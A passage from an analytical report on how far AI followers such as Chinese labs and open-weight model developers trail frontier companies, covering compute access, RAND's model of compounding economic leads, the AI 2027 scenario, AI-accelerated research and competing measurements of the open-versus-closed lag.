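Relying on domestic chips hurts training most. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips would need about 49 days for the main training run of a model like Kimi K3. The same number of Nvidia's GB300 chips could in theory do it in about five. Chinese companies can still train large models on domestic hardware. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it used more than 50,000 domestic chips to train LongCat 2.0, a capable model that is well below the frontier. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) reports that it intends to use them to answer users' requests, not to train models. If each chip provides roughly half the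 compute of an H100, 160,000 of them would provide about a twentieth of the compute OpenAI already had at the end of 2025.

New data centres are likely to widen the difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Huawei's site at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, will grow from 81,000 H100-equivalents to 141,000 by early 2028. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million by then.

Policy could move the ratio in the other direction. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States allowed three million of Nvidia's older H200 chips into China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Smuggling also adds some computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade figures for 2024 and 2025 that are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia.

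Because the formula uses the logarithm of *R*, even large changes in the ratio have moderate effects on the lag. With *G* at 15, each doubling of *R* adds about three months. Raising *R* from 10 to 100 would double the lag, from 10 months to 20.

The arrival date of advanced AI matters here because chip supply takes years to change. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. China's memory shortage should ease from 2028, but it probably will not have its own advanced chip-making machines until after 2030. If advanced AI arrives in 2028, Chinese developers will most likely have far less compute than their American rivals. By 2045 China could have a competitive chip industry, though Nvidia and its suppliers will have had the same years to improve. Even if China caught up, Mistral would gain little, since it can already buy Nvidia's chips but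 lacks the money to buy enough of them.

### Followers that aim for cheapness

Some followers may be behind partly because they are not trying to build the most capable model. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers could instead offer the best performance at a low price. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, are Chinese. Their popularity there overstates their share of the whole market, because most people who use Claude do not reach it through OpenRouter.

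Efficient methods help most below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the training compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period they studied. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. A score of 15% is very low, so these figures are weak evidence about the models that businesses want today, but they show how quickly the compute needed for an old capability can fall.

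A developer that concentrates on price could probably shorten its lag somewhat by putting more of its compute into capability. How much depends on the amount it now spends on making models cheap. At MiniMax's scale, the shift would not be enough to catch up. In 2025 Anthropic's budget for research and training compute was about seventeen times MiniMax's entire compute budget.

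## The view that early leads compound

A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power stays the same distance behind if both grow at the same rate. People who think leads compound expect the leader to grow faster because it is ahead. Its better models help it develop the next ones and attract more users, who bring in data and revenue. The revenue pays for hardware to train and run still better models.

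A follower can miss out on the revenue and data new subscribers would bring even when people want its model, as Moonshot did when it had to turn them away in July 2026.

Leads also erode, because rivals copy methods and build their own data centres. A lead compounds only if the gains from being ahead outweigh this erosion. Sytsma's study for RAND, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, uses a mathematical model to work out when that happens.

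### The gaps in the RAND model

Sytsma models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can do any work that people can do. He tracks four gaps between them:

- The technology gap, *x*, is the difference in how good their AI systems and other methods of production are.
- The deployment gap, *z*, is the difference in how much they put AI to work across the economy.
- The hardware gap, *h*, is the difference in the chips, data centres and energy they have for running AI.
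- The capital gap, *k*, is the difference in their other productive assets, such as factories and machines.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are level, and a gap of 1 means the leader has about 2.7 times as much as the follower. Together the gaps determine the income gap, *y*:

*y* = 0.3*k* + 0.7(*x* + *z*)

The leader begins with a head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. After that, the gaps change each year according to three equations:

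change in *x* = λ₁*x* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)

change in *z* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z* − τ × (the amount by which *z* exceeds *h*, if any)

change in *h* = μ*y* + λ₃*h*

The terms with β, ρ and μ represent the feedbacks. A bloc that uses AI more widely learns from the experience and improves its technology (β). Better technology makes wider use worthwhile (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

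The λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. They are normally negative, because the follower imitates the leader and builds up its own industry. A value of −0.14, for example, would halve a gap in about five years. But λ₁ can be positive if better AI speeds up AI development so much that the technology gap widens by itself. The remaining term, τ, slows deployment when the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows.

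Capital can adjust quickly or slowly. In the fast version, each bloc's investment adjusts at once to its productivity, and the income gap equals *x* + *z* when hardware is plentiful. In the slow version, the capital gap moves only 7% to 12% of the way towards the income gap each year, which gives the follower more time to respond.

### When a lead grows and when it fades

If hardware is plentiful, the gaps close when two conditions hold:

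λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ

Even a small head start keeps growing unless leads in technology and deployment tend to fade overall and do so fast enough to outweigh the feedback between them. Sytsma calls this situation, in which the lead keeps growing, a decisive economic advantage.

Suppose that λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so each lead would shrink by nearly a fifth a year on its own. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01, which is less than λ₁λ₂ (0.04), and the lead fades. If they are both 0.9, βρ is 0.81 and the lead grows, even if AI does not improve itself. It roughly doubles each year on the logarithmic scale, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after one year and sixteenfold after two.

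Growth that fast would soon run into a shortage of hardware. A shortage might seem to help the follower, since it limits how much the leader can do with its better technology. But the leader also has more money to spend on hardware. With fast capital and a negative λ₁, its lead still grows if

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

This means that learning from deployment and spending on hardware together outweigh the rate at which leads in technology and hardware fade. If λ₁ and λ₃ are both −0.2 and β is 0.9, the tipping point is a μ of about 0.036, which on Sytsma's scale means spending about 3.6% of national income a year on AI infrastructure. He puts worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 at about $410 billion a year, or roughly 0.4% of world output. In this example, current spending would leave the leader well short of the tipping point even with very strong learning.

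### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated the following 20 years.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technology gap left alone, λ₁ | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research goes out of date; estimates of automated AI research |
| Deployment gap left alone, λ₂ | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
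| Hardware gap left alone, λ₃ | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
| Learning from deployment, β | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Effect of technology on deployment, ρ | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Hardware bottleneck, τ | 0.1 to 0.9 | Chosen to be wide |
| Spending on hardware, μ | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.3% to 10% of national income |

The blocs converged in about 21% of 4,000 simulations. In another 28%, the leader pulled away, but its income was less than 100 times the follower's after 20 years. Most of these cases were mild, with the leader finishing about 30% richer on average. In the remaining 51%, the income gap reached 100-fold, which would require the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for two decades.

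A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged. With fast capital, 46% of simulations reached a 100-fold gap after a three-month head start and 62% after a two-year one, while about a fifth converged in both cases. If this is right, shortening a leader's head start by a few months would limit how far followers fall behind without changing whether the gap widens or closes.

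Self-reinforcing research caused nearly all of the largest gaps. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ₁, and these took about ten years on average to reach it. Spending on hardware drove another 80, and the loop between technology and deployment drove two. These 82 simulations generally took longer.

The shares depend heavily on the ranges, so they are not probabilities. In Sytsma's model, a positive λ₁ is enough to make the lead grow, and he drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the simulations. The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence when hardware is plentiful. At their midpoints βρ is 0.25, while two negative values in the table can produce a λ₁λ₂ of at most 0.108.

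Sytsma also leaves out an effect that would help followers by keeping the rate of catch-up constant however wide the gap becomes, whereas in Comin and Hobijn's model older methods are cheaper to adopt. He acknowledges that if catch-up sped up as the gap widened, leads that grow without limit in his model would settle at a large but finite size.

A more basic limit for this report is that the simulated 20 years begin after advanced AI arrives, when the blocs already have AI that can replace human labour. The simulation therefore provides little direct evidence on whether a long wait beforehand would widen a lead, although the same feedbacks could operate more weakly during that wait.

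### Whether followers could stop it

Sytsma took the simulations that reached a 100-fold gap and reran them with the follower intervening once the leader's income reached five times its own. He tested two strategies at three strengths. Under denial, the follower and its allies restrict the leader's chips and supply chains. Under containment, they use technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each strategy prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years.

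| Strategy | Strength | With self-reinforcing research | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial usually works against a lead that comes from deployment and spending, because the follower can interrupt several links at once, but it rarely works against one that comes from self-reinforcing research. When strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average.

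Starting earlier helped in some cases. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the gaps driven by self-reinforcing research when it began early, compared with 12% when it began at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a follower's action may matter more than its strength. This conclusion fits the cases with self-reinforcing research better than the other cases, where strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points and weak denial often failed.

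These are options for governments. Mistral cannot restrict OpenAI's supply of chips, and a small developer in a leading bloc would not want its own government's rivals to succeed. For such a developer, the more useful finding is that the outcome depends entirely on whether advances in AI speed up further AI research.

### One company's lead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes year by year how such a research feedback loop might work. It is a fictional scenario by a group of forecasters and a blogger, who call it their best guess about how superhuman AI could arrive. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for this, though their median forecasts were somewhat later.

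AI 2027 imagines a leading company, OpenBrain, that starts three to nine months ahead of other companies. It concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. In early 2026, its model Agent-1 lets it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. Later versions raise the pace to twice what it would be without AI, Agent-2 raises it to three times in January 2027, and Agent-3 to four times in March. OpenBrain initially keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 for itself, so rivals cannot use them to speed up their own research.

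The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If computing power kept growing at its old rate, 50% faster algorithmic progress would speed up overall progress by about 25%, and fourfold algorithmic progress would make overall progress 2.5 times as fast. The forecasters also expect diminishing returns. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast.

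The lead becomes far more important later. In *AI 2027*, as summarized in Inference Magazine's review, AI does all AI research by September 2027 and progress is 50 times faster than today. A two-month lead would then amount to more than eight years of progress at today's pace.

Even so, the main follower in the scenario, a Chinese company called DeepCent, gets closer to the leader. In mid-2026 it is about six months behind. China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its weaker models slow its research on algorithms. The government then pools the country's best researchers and much of its hardware, and Chinese spies steal Agent-2, the leader's model. By autumn 2027 DeepCent is two months behind. Better AI greatly speeds up AI research in the scenario, but DeepCent falls no further behind because it gets hold of the leader's model.

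Another objection is that the scenario gives one company too clear a lead. Harms (2025), in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, agrees with much of the scenario but argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are close together and will probably stay that way, because researchers change jobs and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets. OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it.

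The close contest among the three companies in late 2026 supports Harms on this point. One of the scenario's authors later wrote that the race was closer than he had realised. He attributed this partly to OpenAI's stumbles, so he still thought it reasonable to expect one company to lead by a couple of months in a few years' time.

The exchange of staff and ideas that keeps the leading developers close to one another in capability may help smaller developers less. An engineer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic can apply what she knows using a huge cluster of chips. At a small company, she might lack the computing power to do so.

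### The missing open models

Soon after the scenario appeared, the essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don't...* criticised it for ignoring models that anyone can download. At the time, open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. If that lag continued, the frightening models that the scenario describes in 2028 would be available to the public in 2029, yet open models play no part in the rest of the story.

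The criticism slightly overstates the omission. In the scenario's early 2026, several rival models, including an open-weight one, match or beat OpenBrain's previous public model, and OpenBrain responds by releasing a better one. After that, open models have almost no influence on events.

Kokotajlo replied that a minor laboratory might release an open-weight equivalent of the February 2027 model in 2028, although the obvious dangers might stop it. By then, he said, governments and companies would be using many superintelligent systems, which could detect terrorists who used the older model and defend against them. He argued that a year is already a long time in AI and that a model a year behind would be irrelevant during very rapid progress, though he was not confident about what would happen.

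His reply is reasonable as a claim about competition in a fast takeoff, where a developer with last year's model would have little hope of overtaking a leader whose AI had since done decades' worth of research. It is a less convincing reason to leave open models out, because a model too old to compete for the lead can still do a great deal of good or harm. His reply also depends on takeoff speed. If progress stayed near its present pace, a one-year-old open model would remain useful for research, including research by followers.

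In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that open models would fall much further behind because leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances. By early 2026, this had not yet happened. The lag had shrunk from the essay's figure of about a year to about four months, although the two estimates may not use the same method.

One reason may be that some advances are easy to reproduce once people know they are possible. A commenter on the essay points out that many developers copied reasoning models within months. One group spent about $4,500 on extra training for a very small model, which competed with frontier models at high-school mathematics but was poor at everything else. If a research feedback loop produced ideas of this kind, followers would benefit soon after the leader. The lead would last longer if the new ideas worked only with huge amounts of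 computing power.

### How far AI already speeds up AI research

For comparison with the scenario's 2026 forecasts, Anthropic reports, using its own index, that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figures warrant caution, but a rise of this size in six months suggests a real change in how its researchers work.

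Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress. The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would go only about 35% faster. Experiments still take time, and people still have to check results and decide what to do next. A 50% speed-up, like OpenBrain's in early 2026, would also be consistent with Anthropic's finding.

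In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. If they are right, the cause of nearly all the extreme gaps in Sytsma's simulations is still far weaker than those simulations require. But the loops could strengthen quickly as AI takes over more of the work. In the example above, doing 90% of the project instantly would make the whole project ten times as fast, and most of that gain would come from the last few steps of automation.

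### When followers use AI for research too

Followers also use AI to write code, run experiments and prepare training data. They can use their own models or, where the leaders sell to them, the leaders' released models. Using AI to develop better AI can therefore speed up both sides, and the leader extends its lead only if it benefits more from AI than its followers do.

Sytsma's highest values of λ₁ assume that it gets much more. He starts with estimates that automated research would make software progress about four times as fast. He assumes that half of software progress counts towards his broad measure of technology and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives imitation. With software normally improving at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, this gives

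0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

which he rounds down to 0.5. But the calculation assumes that only the leader has automated its research. If the follower's research were three times as fast as before and the leader's four times, the difference would be 1 instead of 3 and the result would be about 0.18. If both became four times as fast, it would be zero.

The calculation also sets λ₁ equal to the speed at which the leader would pull away, but the model multiplies λ₁ by the existing gap to get that speed. The two speeds match only when the gap is 1, which means the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. At larger gaps, the simulated leader speeds up more than the estimates of automated research justify.

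A hypothetical example shows how much access matters. Suppose the leader's models speed up its research enough to double its score on some capability scale every year, and a follower starts four months behind. The table gives the follower's score each January, with its calendar lag in brackets, under three assumptions about the AI it uses.

| Date | Leader | Follower uses its own models equally well | Follower uses the leader's latest models equally well | Follower's own models help it less |
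|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 79 (4 months) | 79 (4 months) | 79 (4 months) |
| Year 2 | 200 | 159 (4 months) | 179 (1.9 months) | 112 (10 months) |
| Year 3 | 400 | 317 (4 months) | 379 (0.9 months) | 159 (16 months) |
| Year 4 | 800 | 635 (4 months) | 779 (0.5 months) | 224 (22 months) |

If a follower relies on its own models and uses them as well as the leader uses its own, it repeats the leader's progress four months later. The capability gap grows from 21 points to 165, so in Sytsma's terms the technology gap can be feeding on itself even though the follower stays four months behind.

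If the follower can use the leader's latest models as soon as the leader can, it gains as many points each year as the leader does. The gap stays at 21 points, which the leader covers in less and less time, so the lag shrinks to about two weeks. In practice, leaders use new models internally before releasing them. If they always waited two months to release them, the follower's lag would shrink towards two months instead of zero.

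The lag grows only when AI helps the follower less than it helps the leader. The last column assumes that the follower's score doubles every two years instead of every year, so its lag grows by six months a year. This could happen if leaders kept their strongest models for themselves, or if the follower could not afford to run enough copies. A leader with ten times the computing power can run far more AI researchers even when both sides have the same model. Diminishing returns would limit this advantage, as they do for OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3, but not remove it.

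Revenue gives leaders an advantage that does not depend on automated research. But a company also differs from Sytsma's blocs in that it can spend money it has not earned. In the scenario, OpenBrain takes in $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing power, so investors must cover at least part of its costs. Followers can also raise money, as Moonshot did in the summer of 2026, or get help from a government, as DeepCent does in the scenario. A follower with few customers can therefore keep competing while investors believe in it, though investors will usually offer more to a company that already has the best model and the most revenue.

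Data from customers is harder to replace with outside money, because some of it comes only from watching people use a product at scale. But old data loses value as models and tasks change. Hardware loses value too, and under Sytsma's ranges a hardware lead halves in about two to seven years without further investment. If AI took decades to automate most of its own research, a leader would have to renew these advantages many times before the research feedback became strong.

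## How far behind followers have been since 2022

Followers' lag should have shrunk since 2022 if time favours them, and grown if leads compound. Most measurements compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Estimates for recent models range from about two to ten months, and much of the spread comes from how each analyst measured the lag.

### How to measure a lag

To measure the lag, an analyst counts the days between the release of an open-weight model and that of a closed model of equal ability. Choosing the closed model is the hard part. Llama 3.1 405B, the best open-weight model when Meta released it on 23 July 2024, has at least three plausible matches.

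| Closed model | Released | Reason to treat it as the match | Lag of Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | First model at this general level | 16 months |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | First to score at least as high on Raschka's index | 71 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | Best model of the time, with a lead too small to be significant | 33 days |

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that Llama took more than a year to match GPT-4's abilities. Raschka gives a lag of 71 days, which is the time between the releases of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so by its estimate the gap had closed.

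The answers differ so much because the frontier had hardly moved. On the ECI, GPT-4 scored 126, Llama 3.1 scored 128.1 and GPT-4o scored 128.4. The frontier rose by only about 2.4 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so one point corresponded to about six months of lag. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, one point corresponds to less than a month. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the slow progress to OpenAI building GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster.

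The 16-month figure is roughly how long people waited for a downloadable model as good as GPT-4, though Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as matching it after about 14 months. The 71-day figure is a better guide to whether followers are catching up with leaders, but it overstates followers' progress whenever leaders pause.

The measured lag also depends on which days the analyst includes. Raschka measures it on the day a developer publishes the weights. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate averages over every day, including the weeks when an ageing open model has no successor. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) lists 23 open models that each beat all earlier ones, about one every two months from 2023 to June 2026. At that rate, averaging over every day adds about a month to the lag measured on release days.

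### The measurements side by side

Other analysts use different tests and targets. Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide the years since 2022 into three eras and measure how long open models took to pass each era's first leading model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the result of trend lines that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted to models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. A mid-2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks records when the first closed model and the first open model passed each score threshold, with thresholds usually set at steps of 5%. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate lags for particular skills.

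| Source | Period or date | What counts as catching up | Models and tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Score not significantly lower | Best open and closed models, ECI | 3.5 months (headline figure: 3) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Score not significantly lower | Best open and closed models, ECI | 4 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison | Mid-2026 | Passing the same score threshold | First open and closed models past each threshold, nine public and eight private tests | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private |
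| yaroslavvb | Up to 17 June 2026 | Equal or higher score | 23 record-setting open models, Artificial Analysis index | 2.2–9.8 months, latest 3.4 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | 2022 to 2026 | Passing the first leading model of an era | Selected models, different tests for each era | 8.5 months, then 4.8 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Data to 1 September 2026 | Reaching the same point on a fitted trend | Open and closed models, time horizons | 4.4 months |
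| Epoch AI | 16 October 2026 | Reaching the earlier closed frontier | GLM-5.3, cyber version of the ECI | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | May 2024 to December 2026 | Equal or higher score | Leading open models, fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index | About 2–6 months at release |

On general tests with public questions, most recent results show a lag of two to six months. The lag in cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, seems somewhat longer. Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, 6–7 months behind. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of 4–7 months, down from 6–10 earlier, which suggests that followers have gained ground. Open models trail by about seven months on an Epoch AI test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Scores on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a model seven months behind can score far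 lower than a new one.

### Why Epoch AI's lag and gap disagree

Epoch AI's 8-point gap for early 2026 is wider than a four-month lag would produce at the usual pace of progress. Uneven progress may explain part of the mismatch, but the matching rule explains more.

Every ECI score has a margin of error, so Epoch AI resamples the test results many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations, so an open model that is probably worse can still count as having caught up. The 8-point gap is the average difference between the best closed and best open scores, without this allowance. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. At 15 points a year, six months is 7.5 points, which is within the gap's margin of error of 7 to 11 points.

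Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how much the rule can matter. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released 153 days earlier, had scored 1.9 points more, so under a strict rule K2.6 was at least 153 days behind. If leads of up to 2.6 points are small enough to ignore, K2.6 was level with both Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December. The count could then start as late as 5 February, when Anthropic and OpenAI released models about 4 points ahead of K2.6, and the lag would be 74 days.

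The 5% rule can shorten the measured lag when a model has few test results. Fewer results mean a wider margin of error, which makes it easier for the model to count as level with a better one.

The estimate for 2023 to 2025 has the same mismatch, with 3.5 months alongside 7 points. It also counts differences that are not significant as ties. Its uncertainty range is 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI describes the later gap as slightly larger, but a rise from 3.5 to four months is too small to show that followers fell further behind.

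### Public and private tests

Developers can raise a model's score on a public test by training it on the test's questions, or on very similar tasks, without improving it much at anything else. This is harder with a private test, whose questions the examiners keep secret. If followers tune their models to public tests more than leaders do, they should appear further behind on private tests.

The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open models trailed by 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. On both kinds of test, the lag was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards. The results were almost the same for Chinese open models alone, except that their lag was longer before July 2024.

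Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. All three reasoning tests were private, so part of it may come from a weakness in reasoning. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some of the private tests were only partly secret, and OpenAI had access to questions from one of them, FrontierMath. All of these factors would make open models look further behind than they are.

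Followers have ways to train for well-known tests. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes a market in training environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. The leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new environments, and followers buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Some environments closely resemble tests in the Artificial Analysis index. Distillation may also raise scores more on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones.

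Averaging many tests into one index can hide these differences. In another issue of Interconnects, Lambert suspected that the Artificial Analysis index had become somewhat unrepresentative of the true frontier, and doubted that open models were closer to that frontier than ever. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* reports that the analyst firm RedMonk found Moonshot's Kimi K3 third on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public test of software repair, but tenth on the Vals Index, which is closer to everyday work with AI agents.

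Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues preferred Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 outscored it on the tests they had chosen. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, but largely to the limits of benchmarks.

The private figure of 8–10 months is probably the better guide to how far behind followers will be when AI that can do AI research arrives. Research problems are new by definition, so nobody can practise on them beforehand. But the figure is uncertain because it comes from eight tests with uneven coverage of open models.

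### Whether catch-up times are halving

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. For each era, they chose four tests and set the best result to 100. They argue that models from 2023 and 2026 should not be compared on the same tests, because each generation of models becomes too capable for its tests.

| Era | First leading closed model | Open model that passed it | Time taken |
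|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo (score 75.7) | Llama 3.1 405B (86), July 2024 | 17–20 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | Updated DeepSeek R1 (78), May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6 (56.3), April 2026 | 4.8 months |

Based on release dates, the time for the first era is nearly 20 months if counted from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, or nearly 17 months if counted from March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. Scores from different eras are not comparable, because the tests and the models that set the 100 mark differ.

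Three eras allow only two comparisons, and both depend on which models are chosen. Cloutier and colleagues start the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent (a model that uses tools to carry out long tasks). But OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, did better on their tests, and no open model passed it until Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 72.4 six months later. With GPT-5.2 as the target, the catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to six, a drop of less than a third.

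The 8.5-month lag for the reasoning era is even less certain. On Raschka's index, the original R1 matched o1-preview after 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues put the same model 12.1 points behind and count only the update released four months later as catching up. If R1 did catch up in 4.3 months, the lag did not fall between the reasoning and agentic eras.

The first era may also have ended earlier than the table suggests. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released six weeks before Llama 3.1, was nearly 6 points ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo in Epoch AI's scores from October 2025.

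A bigger problem is that the target, the first leading model of an era, stays fixed while newer models advance the frontier. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, it was still about 6 ECI points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which had been out for more than six weeks. A follower could pass the first leading model sooner in each era and still be just as far behind the newest one.

Leaders have also sped up. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the interval between leaders' releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals puts followers roughly 2.4 to 2.8 releases behind in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third. The comparison is rough because releases now probably bring smaller improvements, but it fits a constant distance between leaders and followers at least as well as a shrinking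 one.

The cycle that Cloutier and colleagues describe is more convincing than the halving. A leader jumps ahead with a breakthrough, then others work out what it did and close the gap. If this continues, followers will seem to have made lasting progress when the lag is measured late in a cycle. And if advanced AI depends on a new breakthrough, it will arrive at the start of a cycle, when followers are furthest behind.

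### When Mozilla's trend lines would cross

Mozilla estimates that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months, as Tom's Hardware reports. If both trends continued, open models would soon overtake closed ones. With a lag of *L* months and doubling times of *D*ₒ for open models and *D*꜀ for closed ones,

months until overtaking = (*L* / *D*꜀) / (1 / *D*ₒ − 1 / *D*꜀)

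The top line is how many doublings open models trail by, and the bottom line is the fraction of a doubling they gain each month. With a lag of 4.4 months, they trail by 0.8 doublings and gain about 0.075 a month, so they would overtake in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027.

This assumes that open models now match closed models from 4.4 months ago. If the lag instead means open models will need 4.4 months to reach the level of today's closed models, they trail by 1.13 doublings and would overtake them in about 15 months.

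The result is very sensitive to the doubling times. If open models doubled every 4.4 months and closed ones every 5.0, a change of half a month each, open models would take about 32 months to overtake closed ones. If the two doubling times were equal, they would never overtake them.

The trend lines, extended backwards, imply a lag of about 8.5 months in November 2025. This agrees well with a test by METR, the nonprofit that produces the time-horizon data. METR found that Kimi K2 could handle tasks of about an hour, roughly the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. But the lines also imply a lag of about a year in January 2025, when R1 was only 4.3 months behind on other tests. Either open models were unusually weak at METR's long tasks, or the trend was not steady over the period.

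The extrapolation also assumes that open models would keep improving faster after reaching the frontier, when their developers would have little left to copy.

Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. The 4.4-month lag is still close to Epoch AI's estimate. The forecast of overtaking is much less reliable than the lag estimate, because it depends on a small difference between two uncertain slopes.

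### Models that the measurements miss

Nearly all the lags compare release dates, but leaders finish their models earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For Anthropic's Mythos, they assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable 5. The lag in the ability to build a model is therefore

lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

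If a leader waits 114 days to release a finished model and a follower releases its own at once, a four-month gap between releases means the follower finished its model nearly eight months after the leader. The longer lag matters more if leaders use unreleased models to speed up their research.

Cloutier and colleagues reject the explanation that followers only seem to be catching up because leaders now spend longer on safety testing. Their two examples suggest that the delay before release has shortened, from 218 days to 114, which by itself would have lengthened the measured lag by more than three months. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and one of the dates is an assumption.

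Followers also delay releasing their models. According to @IT's account of RedMonk's analysis, the wait between an open model's announcement and the publication of its weights has generally grown, and commercial reasons have gradually replaced safety reviews as the cause. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model but took 96 days for Llama 3.1. Using the announcement date therefore gives a shorter lag than using the download date. The announcement date is better for studying competition between laboratories, but only the download date matters to people who want to run the model.

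Missing test results can make the lag look longer or shorter than it is. In October 2025 the best open model with an ECI score was the May version of R1. Alibaba had released a reasoning version of Qwen3 in July, but Epoch AI did not yet have a score for it. It later scored 145.8, 3.6 points above R1, so open models had been closer than the earlier scores suggested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also had no score in Epoch AI's data for early 2026, although yaroslavvb puts it only 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, the shortest lag in that series. The lag can look too short when leaders keep their most capable models private, as they sometimes do. Epoch AI cites this and open models' weaker performance on private tests as reasons why its four-month estimate may be too low.

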